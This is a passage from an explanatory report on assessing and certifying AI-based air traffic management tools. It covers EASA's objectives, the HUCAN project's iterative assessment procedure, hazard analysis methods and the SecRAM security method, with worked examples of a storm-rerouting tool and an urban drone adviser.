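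This difficulty is probably the easiest to manage. EASA has kept the same four building blocks in its new draft, and a description of the users, the operating conditions and the origin of the data will be useful under any likely version of the guidance. The team can note which version of an objective it used and recheck only the objectives that change. This works well for levels 1 and 2, where the guidance is fairly detailed, but the team has much less guidance to use at level 3.

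### Criteria made for one kind of learning

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples with known correct answers, and much of learning assurance depends on having those answers. ISA's landing-time model fits this pattern because the developers can compare each prediction with the actual time once the aircraft lands.

Suppose the team replaced ISA's conventional optimisation program with reinforcement learning. The new program would try out runway sequences in a simulator and receive a reward for keeping delays short. There would be no correct sequence to serve as a label, so an objective about checking labels would not apply. The program's choices would also affect the traffic it handled next, so a fixed set of test cases could miss situations that those choices created. The reward could also be wrong, since a program rewarded only for short delays may learn to leave gaps that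 controllers find uncomfortably tight.

Error rates are harder to define for generative models, which produce text or other content. If such a model explained each runway change in its own words, many different explanations would be acceptable. The team could not measure an error rate until it had decided what counts as a wrong explanation and who should judge.

The industry standard will not soon settle how to certify systems that keep learning in service. According to the HUCAN conference paper, the joint committee has concentrated on offline learning, in which developers train a model and then fix it before use. A system that keeps learning would never have the stable version that such a standard assumes. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* notes that the FAA separates "learned" AI from "learning" AI for this reason and expects additional oversight of learning AI.

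But much of EASA's list concerns the whole system and its users. Controllers need to notice a changed order and be able to correct it just as much when the order comes from reinforcement learning. For the rest of the list, the team can freeze the trained program and judge its results over long runs of simulated traffic. The team can also limit what the program may do. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* describes "safety envelopes" that restrict an AI system's responses to a predefined safe set. For ISA, an envelope could block any sequence that breaks the separation rules, but not one that follows those rules and is still unwise.

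### Wrong verdicts in both directions

A test can reject a good system or accept a bad one. Butler and Finelli call the chance of the first error the producer's risk and the chance of the second the consumer's risk. Reducing one tends to increase the other unless the test gets longer.

Suppose an assessor requires the tower assistant to run for 300,000 hours without a failure. A system that fails exactly at the target rate has only a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the test protects the public well. But a system twice as reliable as the target passes only 22 per cent of the time, and even one ten times as reliable fails the test about once in four attempts.

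If the assessor instead accepts 1,000 hours without a failure, the likely error is to pass an unsafe system. A system ten times more dangerous than the target has a 90 per cent chance of passing, compared with 99 per cent for one that meets the target exactly, so a clean record of this length hardly distinguishes between them.

Assessments based on documents can also be too lenient or too harsh. A team at TRL 3 could appear to satisfy many objectives by writing an excellent concept of operations and a thorough list of operating conditions before anyone has built a system that works. In a first trial of ISA, controllers might miss the blinking that marks a new runway order, and ISA would then fail EASA's objective on tolerating user errors. A funder who saw only the word "failed" could end a promising project over a problem that the team might fix with a small change to the display, such as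 making the signal last until the controller acknowledges it.

The obvious remedy is to allow results other than pass or fail. Lanzi and colleagues explain that in HUCAN's method, if an assessment is too uncertain to show whether a design is acceptable, the team improves the data or the analysis and assesses the design again. A report could also separate problems that the team can fix from those that undermine the whole concept. This remedy only helps if the people who control the funding accept "we don't know yet" as an answer. They may have good reason not to, since a team could give that answer indefinitely.

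### Prescriptive and goal-based criteria

Some of these difficulties depend on how the authority writes its criteria. A prescriptive criterion specifies a solution, for example that a changed runway order must blink for at least ten seconds. A goal-based criterion specifies a result, for example that controllers must notice a change before they clear an aircraft, and the applicant chooses a method and argues that it works. A performance-based criterion adds a measurement, for example that controllers must notice at least 99 per cent of changes in a specified trial.

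EASA's 2024 guidance mixes goal-based and prescriptive styles. Its objective to provide clear explanations is a goal with no threshold, while its objective to provide generalisation bounds is closer to prescription because it specifies a particular kind of evidence.

Contissa and colleagues do not use exactly this division, but they describe four approaches that differ in what the applicant has to show.

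| Approach | What the applicant shows | Main problem for a prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Process-based | The developers followed an agreed process | Exploratory work rarely follows a settled process |
| Property-based | The product has agreed properties, such as robustness and explainability | Experts have not agreed on a sufficient set of properties |
| Risk-based | The applicant has found the hazards and reduced the risk to an acceptable level | The hazards depend on a use that may still change |
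| Licensing | The system performs well in very extensive tests, much as a pilot does to earn a licence | A change to the system may void all the test results |

Most current aviation standards are process-based. The survey questions whether uniform, prescriptive rules set in advance can deal with AI that adapts and behaves unpredictably. It also assesses newer approaches on nine criteria, including safety, accountability, human factors and efficiency. Most of these approaches treat safety as a technical property to establish before approval and pay too little attention to how people and organisations use the system. The survey favours continuing to manage safety during operation, which would also produce some of the evidence that a prototype lacks.

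Goal-based criteria largely remove the mismatch with new kinds of learning, because a goal such as "controllers notice the change" applies to any algorithm. They reduce the problem of changing drafts, since goals tend to last longer than detailed methods. They also help while the design is still undecided, because a team can adopt a goal before choosing a solution.

Performance-based criteria don't supply missing evidence, and may even require more of it. Contissa and colleagues cite a suggestion from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, that an AI-based system might have to complete hundreds of thousands of simulated hours and thousands of real ones. The tower assistant's 300,000-hour test is about that size, and retraining the assistant could force the team to start again.

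Goal-based criteria may make wrong verdicts more likely, because an assessor has to judge whether the applicant's argument is good enough. The HUCAN conference paper found that developers usually know more than regulators about what their systems can do and where they fail. A prescriptive rule limits how far a well-informed applicant can persuade an assessor. I therefore expect a mixture to work best for prototypes, with goals for the design as a whole and fixed rules for things that are easy to check, such as keeping test data separate from training data.

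### What more time solves

The design is open largely because the project is at an early stage. As the project advances, the team replaces provisional assumptions about the operating conditions and the controller's role with decisions. The draft criteria should also settle once EASA adopts its specifications and industry finishes its standard. Criteria for reinforcement learning and generative models will probably follow, but developers may have moved on to other techniques by then.

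As the prototype matures, trials with controllers and data from real traffic will supply some of the missing evidence. But the system will not accumulate hundreds of thousands of failure-free hours before it enters service, and it may never accumulate enough to show that it meets the strictest targets. The authority will therefore have to rely on the design, the development process and a cautious introduction into service as well as on test results.

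Retraining remains a problem as long as anyone updates the system. Updates may become less frequent after approval, but each one then affects a system that people already depend on. If the safety target is moderate, longer tests can reduce the risk of both approving an unsafe system and rejecting a safe one. If the target is strict, even a mature product will have too short a record for statistics alone to distinguish a safe system from one that is ten times more dangerous than the target allows.

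## How can assessment run alongside development?

A team can assess its design early, when much is still uncertain, if it repeats the assessment as the design matures. HUCAN, a SESAR research project, developed a procedure in which the team assesses the current design, uses the results to revise it, and assesses the new version.

According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs the research programme, HUCAN cost just under €1 million and had six partners: the Italian companies Deep Blue and D-Flight, the European University Institute, and the national aerospace research centres of Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. CORDIS's *Holistic Unified Certification Approach for Novel systems based on advanced automation*, a report on the project's first year, describes plans for a new certification method and for guidelines with a toolkit for manufacturers and developers. The certification method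 became a procedure for design teams. It leads to design changes rather than a certificate, and EASA or a national authority would still decide on approval under its own rules.

The procedure also covers automation without AI. Contissa and colleagues define advanced automation as a system that works without human intervention under specified conditions, and a conventional program can do that too.

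### Preparing an assessment

Before each assessment, the team makes four decisions, which Stroeve and colleagues call the "assessment compass". It determines the system's level of automation, then its technology and human readiness levels. The readiness levels limit which assessment methods the team can use. For example, a team that has only a sketch of a display can ask controllers to comment on it but can't run a realistic simulation.

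Next, the team and its stakeholders choose which of HUCAN's ten performance areas to assess. Five concern how well the system works: safety, security, resilience, efficiency and human factors. Three concern who answers for it: accountability, responsibility and liability. The last two are social and environmental sustainability. The project drew these areas from the AI Act, the European Commission's ethics guidelines and EASA's own documents. The range is wide because a system can satisfy a safety assessor and still fail. Controllers may refuse to use it if they fear prosecution for following its advice, or their employer may find that it saves no time.

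Finally, the team goes through the authority's whole list of certification objectives and selects those that apply now, given the level of automation, the type of AI, the chosen performance areas and the maturity of the design. EASA adjusts its objectives only for AI level and assurance level, so maturity is HUCAN's addition. The team must list every objective it leaves out, because it may be needed in a later assessment.

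### The seven steps

The assessment has seven steps, which Stroeve and colleagues adapted from existing procedures for assessing safety risk. To illustrate them, suppose a team is developing a tool that helps air traffic controllers steer aircraft around thunderstorms. A learned model predicts where a storm will move, and the tool proposes a new route for each affected aircraft. The controller accepts the route or chooses another, and a data link sends the chosen route to the cockpit. The tool is at EASA's level 2A and has reached TRL 4 and HRL 4. The team wants to know whether the tool can move to TRL 5 and HRL 5.

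1. **Set the objectives, scope and criteria.** The team decides what the assessment will cover and what counts as good enough. At low readiness levels the scope is often broad, with little detail about each part. Later assessments may concentrate on one interaction, such as how a controller reads the display. The storm team chooses safety, human factors and efficiency. It postpones liability because it does not yet know which organisation would operate the tool.

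2. **Describe the sociotechnical system.** The description covers the equipment, the people, their tasks and the operating conditions. It also includes the assumptions that fill gaps in the design. The storm team assumes that one proposal in 1,000 is faulty, meaning that it would take the aircraft into a storm, and that the data link loses one message in 1,000. It also assumes that controllers notice 95 per cent of lost messages and give the route by radio instead.

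3. **Identify varying conditions.** These include ordinary variation, such as differences in reaction time, as well as rare events such as a failed radar feed. The team collects them from lists of known hazards, safety studies and brainstorming sessions. Typical errors of the AI technique belong here too.

4. **Construct critical scenarios.** The team combines the conditions into sequences of events that could seriously affect a performance area. In one scenario, a storm grows faster than predicted, the tool proposes a route through it, and a busy controller accepts. The team can use the same scenario to study the danger to the aircraft, the reason the controller missed the error and, later, who might be liable.

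5. **Assess the performance areas.** This usually takes the most work. HUCAN offers a toolbox of 15 methods, from structured discussions to computer simulation, with the readiness levels at which each is useful. The results should include the uncertainties and the factors that affect performance most.

6. **Evaluate the results together.** The team compares each result with its criterion and looks at all the areas at once, since an improvement in one may harm another.

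7. **Improve the assessment.** If the results are too uncertain for a conclusion, the team gathers more data, extends its models or tries another method, and then returns to step 5.

The assessors do not redesign the tool. They report which scenarios and conditions caused poor results, and the design team decides what to change.

### Criteria and ratings

A criterion can be absolute or relative. An absolute criterion sets the required performance on a fixed scale. A common example is a risk matrix, a grid showing which combinations of severity and likelihood are acceptable. A relative criterion compares the new system with a reference, usually the current way of working. It may require an improvement of a certain size or allow only a limited decline.

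Stroeve and colleagues note that absolute criteria are less common outside fields such as safety, so teams may need relative ones elsewhere. Relative criteria are convenient for prototypes because a team can test the old and new ways of working in the same simulator, and some of the simulator's flaws will affect both results equally. But a team that uses a relative criterion assumes that current practice is good enough, and some concepts have no obvious reference. For example, nobody currently coordinates large numbers of air taxis over a city.

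HUCAN's basic scale has three ratings. "Acceptable" means good performance. "Tolerable" means middling performance that people may accept in return for benefits in other areas. "Unacceptable" means performance too poor to accept whatever the other results are. The storm team might set these criteria, of which the first two are absolute and the third is relative:

| Performance area and measure | Acceptable | Tolerable | Unacceptable |
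|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: flights that enter a storm, per 100,000 rerouted flights | 25 or fewer | More than 25, up to 100 | More than 100 |
| Human factors: share of faulty proposals that controllers catch | 95% or more | 80% to just under 95% | Under 80% |
| Efficiency: route length compared with routes that controllers plan alone | At least 2% shorter | Equal or less than 2% shorter | Longer |

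If the evidence cannot distinguish between two ratings, the team gives the area both. A single rating would force the team to guess optimistically or pessimistically, and a manager could not tell that guess from a well-supported finding. A double rating also shows the team that it may need better evidence more than a better design. An area that the team has not assessed receives no rating.

### Three rounds with the storm tool

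In the first round, controllers review recorded traffic that includes 20 faulty proposals. They catch 15 of them, or 75 per cent. If the 20 cases are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true detection rate is about 53 to 89 per cent. Human factors is therefore rated as either unacceptable or tolerable.

The safety result depends on the same figure. Out of 100,000 rerouted flights, 100 would receive a faulty proposal, and controllers would miss between 11 and 47 of these. The data link would lose another 100 messages, of which controllers would miss five. Between 16 and 52 flights would therefore enter a storm, a rate that is either acceptable or tolerable. Efficiency is acceptable, since the routes are 6 per cent shorter than those controllers plan alone.

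The team cannot reach a verdict on this evidence, so it improves the assessment. It could instead have gone straight to a redesign, which HUCAN allows when uncertainty is high for several scenarios and performance areas. But a larger test is easy to run here and might show that the design is already good enough.

In the second round, a larger group of controllers reviews 200 faulty proposals and catches 140. The interval for the catch rate narrows to 63 to 76 per cent, so the human factors rating is clearly unacceptable. Safety is now tolerable, at 29 to 42 flights per 100,000. One unacceptable rating keeps the tool at its current readiness levels, however good the other results are. Too many tolerable ratings without enough benefit would have the same effect.

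The assessors report that most of the missed errors involved fast-growing storms. The designers respond by drawing the predicted outline of the storm over each proposed route.

In the third round, controllers catch 180 of another 200 faulty proposals. The interval for the catch rate is 85 to 93 per cent, so human factors are tolerable. The safety estimate improves to between 12 and 20 flights per 100,000, which is now acceptable. Controllers also reject some good proposals, so routes are only 4 per cent shorter than before the tool, but efficiency is still acceptable. The tool can advance if the team and its stakeholders agree that the benefits justify a display with which controllers still miss about one in ten faulty proposals.

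HUCAN has no formula for that last decision. A controllers' union and an airline could look at the same three ratings and disagree about whether the tradeoff is fair. The procedure at least requires people to agree on criteria before they see the results, which makes it harder to move a threshold after a disappointing result.

Stroeve and colleagues also give no rule for when to abandon a system. They say the combined results may show that a system is not worth pursuing, but the three conclusions they offer are to redesign, to advance or to deal with the uncertainty. They set no limit on the number of rounds, so a funder who wants one has to add it, for example by paying for at most two rounds of better evidence.

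### How assumptions become requirements

The storm tool's good safety rating depends on the assumptions from step 2. If the data link lost one message in 100, controllers would fail to notice 50 lost messages per 100,000 flights instead of five. Between 57 and 65 flights would then enter a storm, and the safety rating would be only tolerable.

When the tool advances, the assumed failure rate becomes a requirement that the link lose no more than one message in 1,000. Stroeve and colleagues describe this step for a communication link, and they treat operating limits the same way. If an assessment assumed a certain range of aircraft speeds, the next design may have to stay within that range. Such a requirement is justified only because the results were good enough under the assumption. The failure rate is still a target, and somebody has to measure the real link at a later level. If the link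 is worse than assumed, the team can improve it or repeat the assessment with the measured rate.

The assessment can also help set assurance levels, because it shows which parts the overall result is most sensitive to. If the link lost messages twice as often as assumed, between 17 and 25 flights per 100,000 would enter a storm, which is just within the acceptable range. If the model instead produced twice as many faulty proposals, the figure would be between 18 and 35, which might not be acceptable. The team therefore has a reason to demand more rigour in developing the model than in developing the link.

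Assumptions about people are harder to turn into requirements. The team cannot require a controller to notice 95 per cent of lost messages in the way it can require a level of performance from a link. It can require an alert for each lost message, training in how to respond, and a trial that measures how often controllers notice. That rate may change as controllers get used to the tool in service. Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025), in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, warn that wrong assumptions about how people interact with technology often lead to breakdowns. They argue that safety assurance has to continue throughout a system's life because the safety case from the design stage may prove inadequate in operation.

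Nobody has yet used HUCAN's procedure to show that the numerical version of this process works on a real AI prototype. Stroeve and colleagues used mainly qualitative methods in their trial and list the lack of quantitative requirements among its limitations.

### Comparing SESAR's rules with EASA's objectives

A SESAR project already has to produce many documents and test results to show that its concept is maturing. HUCAN's second product is a set of preliminary guidelines for using this work to address EASA's objectives too. The guidelines are based on a comparison of the SESAR project handbook with Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper.

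Lanzi and colleagues describe a five-step method that other researchers could repeat. They wrote research questions to define the scope, then selected five activities that appear in both sets of documents: defining the operational concept, safety, security, human factors and ethics. For each activity, they used a checklist to compare the objectives, the documents, the people involved and the timing. This revealed duplicated work, mismatches and evidence that could serve both purposes. They used these findings to write the guidelines and a toolkit, and finally planned how to test and extend them.

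They compared only objectives and left the detailed certification specifications and means of compliance to EASA. A SESAR document that matches an EASA objective on the checklist is therefore promising evidence, but EASA has not agreed to accept it.

For the operational concept, EASA concentrates on how users interact with the AI, what explanations different people need and how to classify the automation. SESAR looks more broadly at how the new system fits into the rest of air traffic management. Lanzi and colleagues suggest adding a structured description of the operating conditions, including the operational design domain, to two documents that SESAR projects already write: the description of the operational service and its environment, and the technical specification. They also suggest that projects describe how the system will explain itself as part of the new way of working, and that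 SESAR add measures of the quality of explanations.

The storm team could follow this advice with little extra work. It has to describe its concept for SESAR anyway, and in the same document it could record which kinds of storm the model covers and what the controller sees when a storm falls outside them.

SESAR has a mature human factors process, with practical tools and guidance for each stage of development. EASA has objectives for human factors but no standard methods for assessing them and no performance indicators specific to AI. HUCAN's guidelines therefore recommend combining SESAR's methods with EASA's objectives, and adding measures of trust and of how well people and AI work together. This is probably the most useful finding for a team with an early prototype, because the team can start collecting human factors evidence with methods its specialists already know.

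The largest gap concerns learning assurance, for which Lanzi and colleagues found no clear counterpart in SESAR's rules. HUCAN left learning assurance methods out of its toolbox because EASA and others had recently developed many. That was reasonable, but learning assurance accounts for nearly half the objectives in Issue 02. A team could follow SESAR's rules and use HUCAN's toolbox up to TRL 6 and still have almost no evidence for these objectives. The team has to plan that work separately and early, because it cannot easily reconstruct later where its training data came from or how the data was cleaned.

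### Systems outside the procedure

Stroeve and colleagues exclude adaptive systems, which keep learning in service and so never have a stable version to assess. The team would also have to assess whether the operator could track such a system's changes and keep performance acceptable. Stroeve and colleagues expect this analysis to be complex and uncertain.

They have not studied generative AI, which they think will need additional methods. Lanzi and colleagues worry that standards bodies may stretch requirements for supervised learning to cover generative AI and reinforcement learning. They call for separate assurance methods for problems such as invented facts and unexpected behaviour.

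Stroeve and colleagues include reinforcement learning among the techniques that their procedure can cover, which is compatible with the claim that it needs new assurance methods. The procedure's seven steps treat the AI as one part of a larger system and mostly do not depend on how it learned. If the storm tool learned its routes by trial and error in a simulator and the team then froze it, assessors could still test what the tool proposed and how controllers reacted. The new methods are needed to show that the training process was sound, which good results in those tests would not establish.

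The comparison with SESAR also needs updating because it used Issue 02 of EASA's guidance, which EASA has since widened in the draft Issue 03. The five-step method would still work, but the guidelines will be incomplete for level 3 systems and the newly covered techniques.

### Does postponing objectives weaken the criteria?

The storm tool could advance after an assessment of three of ten performance areas and only some of EASA's objectives. An authority would never approve a finished product on that basis, so HUCAN might make the criteria too easy.

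Formally, HUCAN cannot waive any of EASA's objectives, and every objective that applies to the finished system will still apply when the team seeks approval. Moving from level 4 to level 5 permits the team to continue its research, and the storm tool would not yet guide any real aircraft. Demanding complete evidence at this stage would stop nearly every project, including those that could have met the criteria later.

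A team risks postponing an objective until it has become hard to meet. Even when the evidence for an objective has to wait, the team must make the design choices behind it early. The storm team cannot give a final limit on the model's error on new data while the model is still changing. But if it uses all its storm recordings for training now, it will have no independent data left to calculate that limit.

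HUCAN's safeguard is the list of postponed objectives. The team reviews the authority's objectives before every assessment, so an objective it left out at TRL 4 should come up again at TRL 5. A funder or new team member can also use the list to see how much work lies ahead, which they could not see from the ratings alone.

A bare list is a weak safeguard, however. Stroeve and colleagues require the team to record which objectives it has left out, but they do not ask for a deadline or for interim precautions. A more useful version for the storm tool might look like this:

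| Postponed objective | Why the evidence must wait | Due at | What the team must do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the model's error with new data | The model is still changing | TRL 6 | Set aside storm recordings that nobody uses for training |
| Detection of inputs outside the model's limits | The operating conditions are provisional | TRL 5 | Record the range and distribution of the training data |
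| Tolerance of controllers' errors | The test needs a realistic simulator | HRL 6 | Let controllers withdraw a route after accepting it |
| Checks after installing the model on operational equipment | The team has not chosen the equipment | TRL 7 | Avoid a model too large for any likely equipment |

The last column matters most because it keeps later compliance possible while the evidence is missing. Recording why an objective does not apply yet also helps. An objective set aside because the design is immature will apply as the design develops, but one set aside because of the level of automation will apply only if that level rises. The team may overlook the second kind when it adds a function that acts without the controller's approval.

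The deadlines in the table are invented. Stroeve and colleagues do not specify when each objective should be met, so two teams could reasonably choose different deadlines. A common timetable would make it easier to compare projects and harder for a team to keep postponing its most difficult objectives. It could be based on the certification readiness level. Lanzi and colleagues report that the European aircraft research programme Clean Sky introduced this measure alongside the TRL scale.

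Until there is such a timetable, someone outside the team should read the list. They may notice that the team has postponed the same objective at three successive levels, which suggests that the team does not know how to meet it. By TRL 8, the list should contain only objectives that do not apply to the system at all, each with a reason that the authority accepts.

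## How can safety and security be assessed before the design is settled?

A team with an early prototype can work out how an accident might happen and which design choices would prevent it, even though it can't measure how often the system will cause one. Several methods for doing this need little more than a description of the concept.

Suppose a team is building an adviser for drone traffic over a city. A human coordinator watches the drones on a screen. When a delivery drone is about to cross the path of a medical helicopter, the adviser recommends that the drone stop and hover. If the coordinator accepts, the system sends the instruction over a data link. The adviser is at EASA's level 2A and TRL 3. Its prediction model works on a laptop with made-up traffic, but the team has not designed the display, chosen the data link or decided how many drones one coordinator will handle.

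### Five ways to look for hazards

| Method | What the team needs | What the team gets | Useful at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety scanning | An outline of the concept and somebody who knows it well | A list of topics that need attention | TRL 1 to 6 |
| Agent-based simulation | A model of each person and machine, including how they vary and fail | Estimates of how often things go wrong, and what affects them most | TRL 2 to 9 |
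| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | A step-by-step description of the operation and a mixed group of experts | Hazards, with causes, consequences and possible safeguards | TRL 3 to 9 |
| Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) | A list of parts and their functions | The effect of each part's failure on the whole | TRL 3 to 6 |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | A diagram of who controls what | Unsafe instructions and the situations that lead to them | Probably from TRL 2 or 3 |

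The first four ranges come from the 2026 version of HUCAN's method table, by Stroeve and colleagues. In the 2025 version, HAZOP's range ended at TRL 6. STPA is not in HUCAN's toolbox, though Stroeve and colleagues suggest adding it, so its range is an estimate based on the information the method needs.

Safety scanning uses a questionnaire about 22 "safety fundamentals", which are basic design criteria for safe operations. They cover regulation, safety management, the operation itself and the safety architecture. Somebody who knows the concept answers 108 questions with yes, partially or no, and justifies each answer in writing. One question is whether the concept changes staffing requirements. The drone team can't answer it properly until it knows how many drones one coordinator can handle, so a safety analyst would mark staffing for further work. The scan is quick (under two hours for the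 runway assistant ISA), but it can't show whether a design is acceptable.

In FMEA, the team takes each part of a system in turn and asks how it could fail, what the failure would do to the rest of the system and how anyone would notice. If the feed of helicopter positions froze, for example, the adviser would predict from old positions and might recommend nothing. Engineers developed the method for physical parts that break, and Stroeve and colleagues warn that it has limits for software, AI and human behaviour. *TRS Yellow Volume* (2025), from the German car industry association VDA, similarly notes that companies still typically analyse software risks with methods made for hardware, and names FMEA in particular. The drone team could list "wrong prediction" as a failure of the model, but FMEA would do little to help them find the traffic or weather that causes wrong predictions.

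STPA treats an accident as a problem of control. The team names the losses it wants to prevent, then draws who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. For each instruction, the team asks what would happen if it were missing when needed, given when unsafe, given too early or too late, or applied for the wrong length of time. The team then works out how each of these could happen.

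This method can reveal accidents in which nothing breaks. Suppose a helicopter pilot sees a drone ahead and turns to pass behind it, through the space it is about to leave. If the adviser stops the drone at that moment, the drone stays in the helicopter's new path. The pilot and the adviser each acted sensibly, and an FMEA would have no failed part to examine. Outside aviation, *New approaches for automated vehicles certification*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), includes the method among its approaches for self-driving vehicles.

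Among these methods, agent-based simulation is the main source of numerical estimates. Programmers write a small model of each agent (here the drones, the helicopter, the coordinator and the adviser), including its normal behaviour and random variations such as slow reactions or lost messages. The computer then simulates thousands of days and counts how often a drone comes too close to the helicopter. Researchers have assessed aircraft collision avoidance systems this way, modelling sensor errors and differences in how pilots respond.

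A team can start simulating at TRL 2, but most of the inputs will be guesses, and the estimated accident rate will be no more reliable than those guesses. The simulation can still show which guesses affect the estimate most, so the team knows what to measure first.

### A hazard study of the drone adviser

A HAZOP is a structured brainstorming session. The group usually includes the designer, an engineer, a human factors specialist and someone who does the job, with a chair and a secretary. They divide the operation into steps and apply guidewords such as "not done", "sooner than", "later than" and "other than" to each step. For every deviation that could matter, the secretary records the cause, the consequence, how people would notice it, the existing defences and any recommendations.

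The drone team examines the step in which the adviser recommends that a drone stop for a helicopter. The group first considers "not done" and finds that the adviser would have nothing to recommend if the helicopter's position were missing. The coordinator could still step in, but only if the display shows helicopters from a separate source, and nobody has designed the display yet. The group then considers "other than" and identifies a case in which the adviser stops the wrong drone while the one in danger flies on.

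The group spends most of its time on "later than", the case where the adviser makes the right recommendation but too late for the drone to stop before it enters the protected area around the helicopter. The group estimates that a coordinator needs 5 to 20 seconds to read and accept a recommendation, the data link 1 to 3 seconds to deliver it, and the drone 2 to 5 seconds to stop. The whole sequence could take 8 to 28 seconds.

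To judge the risk, the team uses a risk matrix. This one is invented, like the rest of the case:

| How often it happens | Drone enters the protected area | Drone hits the helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| More than once a year | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Between once a year and once in 100 years | Tolerable | Unacceptable |
| Between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
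| Less than once in 10,000 years | Acceptable | Tolerable |

The group expects about 1,000 crossings a year in which a drone has to stop for a helicopter. Its members' estimates of how often the recommendation would be late range from one in 5,000 to one in 100. If every late recommendation lets a drone into the protected area, this would happen between 0.2 and 10 times a year. That range spans the top two rows of the matrix, so the hazard's rating is "tolerable or unacceptable". The group can't place the hazard in the collision column because nobody knows how many of these drones would hit the helicopter.

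The team can derive a requirement even from this vague result. If the slowest sequence takes 28 seconds, the adviser should make its recommendation at least 30 seconds before the drone would enter the protected area. The study also gives the team a reason to show helicopters on the display independently of the adviser.

The 30-second requirement then shows a problem with the concept, because a helicopter taking off from a hospital roof may reach a drone's path in 20 seconds. The city could keep drones away from hospitals, which would lengthen some deliveries. Or the adviser could stop the drones itself and let the coordinator override it. The drones would then not have to wait for the coordinator to react, but the adviser would move from EASA's level 2A to 2B, which adds certification objectives. At TRL 3 the team can still choose between these designs without much rework.

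The team cannot yet conclude that the adviser is safe, or even that it can meet the new requirement. The estimate of 20 seconds for a slow coordinator is a guess, because the display hasn't been built. If a slow coordinator actually took 40 seconds, the slowest sequence would take 48 seconds and the requirement would be far too weak. Doubling the slowest link delay would add only three seconds, so the team should test coordinators' reaction times before it compares data links.

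More runs on the laptop would not determine the rating either. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,000 simulated crossings without a late recommendation would still be compatible with three late ones a year. The team also can't assume that its list of hazards is complete, because a group can only record what its members think of. Stroeve and colleagues suggest repeating a HAZOP as the design matures, for example at TRLs 4 and 6 and again at 7 or 8, and keeping a log of every hazard and how well the safeguards worked. The later studies can cover procedures and training that do not exist at TRL 3.

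### How SESAR and EASA treat safety

The drone team could use its HAZOP both in a SESAR project and in a later application to EASA, but the two organisations would look for different things in it. In Lanzi and colleagues' comparison, EASA makes safety the main goal and judges the system's technical performance by its effect on safety. SESAR treats safety as one of several kinds of performance that a new concept should deliver, though the concept must still preserve safety.

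EASA addresses applicants in every part of aviation. Its scope ranges from onboard equipment to maintenance and training, throughout a system's life. It explains AI-specific terms but assumes the reader knows how to do a basic safety assessment. SESAR writes mainly for safety specialists in research and demonstration projects, and for the authorities that follow their work. It covers air traffic systems during development, defines its terms at length and specifies which documents a project must deliver.

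The *SESAR 3 Project Handbook* (SESAR 3 JU, 2022; replaced by a new edition in December 2024) provides safety guidance for each stage from TRL 2 to TRL 8. The drone team would find guidance for its present stage in SESAR's rules, but not in EASA's objectives.

To measure safety, SESAR gives its projects predefined performance areas and indicators, whereas EASA leaves developers to define measures for each application. Developers can then choose a measure that suits an unusual system, such as the share of recommendations that arrive at least 30 seconds ahead. But if another team measured only the average warning time, the two systems would be hard to compare. Lanzi and colleagues propose a common set of safety indicators for AI-based systems.

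SESAR's most useful addition is to study success as well as failure. Assessors estimate how much danger the system removes when it works as intended and how much it adds when it doesn't. Suppose coordinators without the adviser would let six drones a year into a protected area. Working as intended, the adviser would reduce this to 0.5, but late recommendations would add between 0.2 and 10. The total would be between 0.7 and 10.5 a year, so the adviser might remove most of the danger or nearly double it.

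If assessors studied only the adviser's failures, they would count just the drones it lets through and might reject a tool that makes the city safer. They would expect a reduction of more than 90 per cent if they studied only its successes. The "net safety benefit" in EASA's draft Issue 03 is based on similar reasoning.

### SecRAM step by step

A security assessment considers deliberate attacks on the system, rather than the accidental hazards discussed so far. SESAR projects use the Security Risk Assessment Methodology (SecRAM) for this. The 2022 handbook recommends a security risk assessment for every project and requires one if the concept is "security critical", meaning that it connects the systems of several organisations and a successful cyberattack could cause an accident, a serious incident or great economic harm across Europe. The drone adviser links delivery companies, a helicopter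 operator and the city, and an attack could cause a collision, so its team would have to do the assessment.

SINTEF's *Integrating cyber security in the European ATM research and development projects* outlines the method, which a team can follow in five steps:

1. **Identify the targets.** SecRAM calls these primary assets. They are information and services rather than objects, and a successful attack on them would harm air traffic. For the drone adviser, they include the helicopter's position and the instruction to stop.

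2. **Evaluate the impact of an attack.** The team considers what would happen if somebody read, changed or blocked each primary asset. If somebody read the instruction to stop, little harm would follow. If somebody changed it, a drone might fly into a helicopter. The team also considers the effects on performance, costs, the environment and reputation.

3. **Find the vulnerabilities.** Every primary asset depends on supporting assets, which are the hardware, software and people that store, process or transmit it. The instruction to stop depends on the adviser's server, the data link and the coordinator. The team looks for weaknesses in each, such as a link that accepts messages without checking who sent them.

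4. **Assess the threats.** The team asks who or what could exploit each weakness and how likely this is. It combines the likelihood with the impact from step 2 to estimate the risk.

5. **Set security requirements.** The team chooses protective measures, which security specialists call controls, and estimates the risk that remains. For the drone adviser, one requirement might be that the system checks the sender of every position report.

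How much of the security assessment a team can do depends on how mature its design is. At TRL 2 it can already name the primary assets, because they follow from the purpose of the system. It can't say much about the supporting assets until it has a technical architecture. Under the 2022 handbook, projects start to model their concept within SESAR's common architecture at TRL 4 and finish the model at TRL 6, so most of the detailed work on vulnerabilities belongs between those levels. Teams test the controls mainly at about TRL 8. The 2026 method table accordingly gives SecRAM a range of TRL 2 to 8, whereas the 2025 version stopped at TRL 6.

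The drone team can therefore do part of the assessment now. It can record that the helicopter's position needs strong protection and use this when it chooses a data link, but it can't estimate the likelihood of an attack on the link until it has chosen one.

### When to test the controls

Lanzi and colleagues also compared SecRAM with the information security part of EASA's 2024 guidance.

| | SecRAM | EASA's 2024 guidance |
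|---|---|---|
| Scope | Information, physical and operational security | Information security, particularly for AI |
| Focus of the analysis | Services, data flows and the connections between them | Subsystems, especially AI components and their data |
| Harm considered | Safety, performance, economic, environmental and reputational | Mainly safety |
| Remaining risk | High risk is not accepted; medium risk needs a written justification | No strict threshold; EASA judges each case in context |
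| Link to maturity | Requirements develop from TRL 2 to TRL 8 | No direct link to TRLs |
| Tests of controls | Mostly at the final stage, with documents before that | Early for controls specific to AI |

SESAR's rule on remaining risk is easier for an early-stage project to use because the team knows in advance that a high risk will stop the project. EASA's approach leaves room for judgement, but a team at TRL 3 can't predict the outcome.

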